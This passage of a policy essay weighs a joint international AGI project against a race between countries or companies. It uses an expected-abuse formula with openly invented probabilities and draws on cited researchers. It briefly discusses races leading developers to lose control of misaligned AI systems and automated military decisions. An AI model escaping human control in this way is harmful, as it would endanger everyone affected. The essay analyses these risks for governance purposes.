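The right side is the average risk of a race, weighted by the probability of each outcome. With invented values of $a_N = 0.3$ and $a_M = 0.05$, the threshold for $a_J$ is 0.175 if the chance of a single winner is 50%, and 0.10 if it is 20%.

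For a given joint project, the formula also shows how likely a single winner has to be before the joint project is safer:

$$d > \frac{a_J-a_M}{a_N-a_M}$$

If the joint project has a 15% chance of abuse, this comes to 0.4. Two people could agree about how dangerous each arrangement is and still disagree about whether to build a joint project, because one expects a close race and the other expects one country to pull far ahead.

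### How likely a single winner is

Today's leading developers are only months apart, but faster AI research could turn a short lead into a long one. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the field must shrink to one project. Larger training runs will leave room for fewer developers, but a second project could still make money if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train. Two developers that each spent $1 trillion, for example, could split $2.5 trillion of revenue and both profit. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly, and a government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best.

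MacAskill and Hadshar expect that if a company came close to AGI, its government would step in, probably in haste and without allies. This would make a national winner more likely even if the race began among companies. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a government can be heavily involved without merging the projects, for instance by giving defense contracts to several of them.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that at most one side can win the race, and that it could be China rather than the United States. They also mention the argument that spies could quickly erase any lead. In their view, China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States should avoid provoking it.

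If the founders of a joint project were all American allies, China might see the project as an attempt at domination and speed up its own program. The joint project would then have to win a race against China before it could hold the only frontier systems.

### How dangerous each outcome would be

The danger from a national winner depends on which country wins. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of abusing its position if it won, and China had a 20% chance of winning and a 70% chance of abuse, the overall chance of abuse would be 30%, as in the example. These numbers are also invented. An American winner would start with elections, courts and a legislature, but Hadshar told Qureshi that such checks developed at human speed and might not work against a huge AI workforce.

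Several rivals could expose one another's abuses, but they wouldn't necessarily protect everyone else. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, governments get their revenue from AI companies instead of from workers' taxes, so they care less about what citizens want. Elections continue, but a small group chooses the candidates and shapes what voters hear. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) imagines the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance. This is one person's illustration, not a finding, but it shows how companies and a government could strengthen one another without a single winner.

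If the chance of a single winner is one in five and such dangers raised $a_M$ from 0.05 to 0.15, the threshold for a joint project would rise from 0.10 to 0.18. But a joint project could also make citizens' work and taxes less important, so the same dangers would raise $a_J$.

The risk from a joint project depends partly on whether it stays joint. Suppose the United States has a 30% chance of taking it over, and that the project would then be as dangerous as a national winner. If the chance of abuse is otherwise 5%, the total is

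$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.125$$

The joint project is safer than a race with a 50% chance of producing a single winner, but more dangerous than a race with a 20% chance. Cutting the chance of a takeover to 10% would reduce the project's total risk to 0.075 and make it safer than either race.

The 5% figure may be too optimistic, because the members could lose control even if none of them took over. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state. It also notes that if an agreement can't end until a particular country joins the project, that country has considerable influence over how long the agreement lasts.

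Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the choice between one project and several. Good versions of both would depend heavily on a competent US government. If it could help build a joint project with strong checks on its power, it could probably regulate companies well too. Supporters and critics of a joint project therefore shouldn't compare the best version of the arrangement they prefer with the worst version of the other.

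### War and loss of control

A race could end badly even if nobody abused their power. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would encourage countries to automate military decisions, which would leave less time to think in a crisis. Governments would also find it hard to judge each other's strength, because they can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. Pressure to be first could also lead developers to neglect safety and lose control of their systems.

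A rough way to include these dangers is to treat them as equally bad as abuse and add them to each side of the formula. If a race carried 5 percentage points more risk of war or loss of control than a joint project, the threshold at $d = 0.2$ would rise from 0.10 to 0.15. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that the total chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. If so, a joint project can't reduce it by more than 10 points. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% could reasonably accept much more concentration of power.

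A joint project reduces these risks only if it reduces racing. A coalition without China would end competition among its members, but if China were still developing frontier AI, it might make competition with China worse.

### Joining forces only if one project pulls ahead

Governments could also keep several projects for now and agree to merge them only if one pulled far ahead. Suppose a joint project has a 15% chance of abuse, there is a 50% chance that one project pulls far ahead, and the other values stay the same. If everyone kept the agreement, the risk of abuse would be 10%, compared with 15% for a joint project from the start and 17.5% for a race with no agreement.

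However, the leader would have to keep its promise just when it had the most to gain from breaking it. In this example, the conditional agreement would still be safer than starting with a joint project as long as the leader broke its promise less than two thirds of the time. The others would also have to notice the leader's advantage before it became decisive, which would require inspectors inside every project.

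Forethought's series includes a related proposal that the United States pause frontier development for a month when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds, and bring other countries together to draft treaties. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear whether this could be enforced. A month is also very little time, since Intelsat's members needed more than two years to negotiate their permanent agreement. Governments would have to write most of the treaty, and settle who would hold the votes and the model weights, before AI crossed the thresholds.
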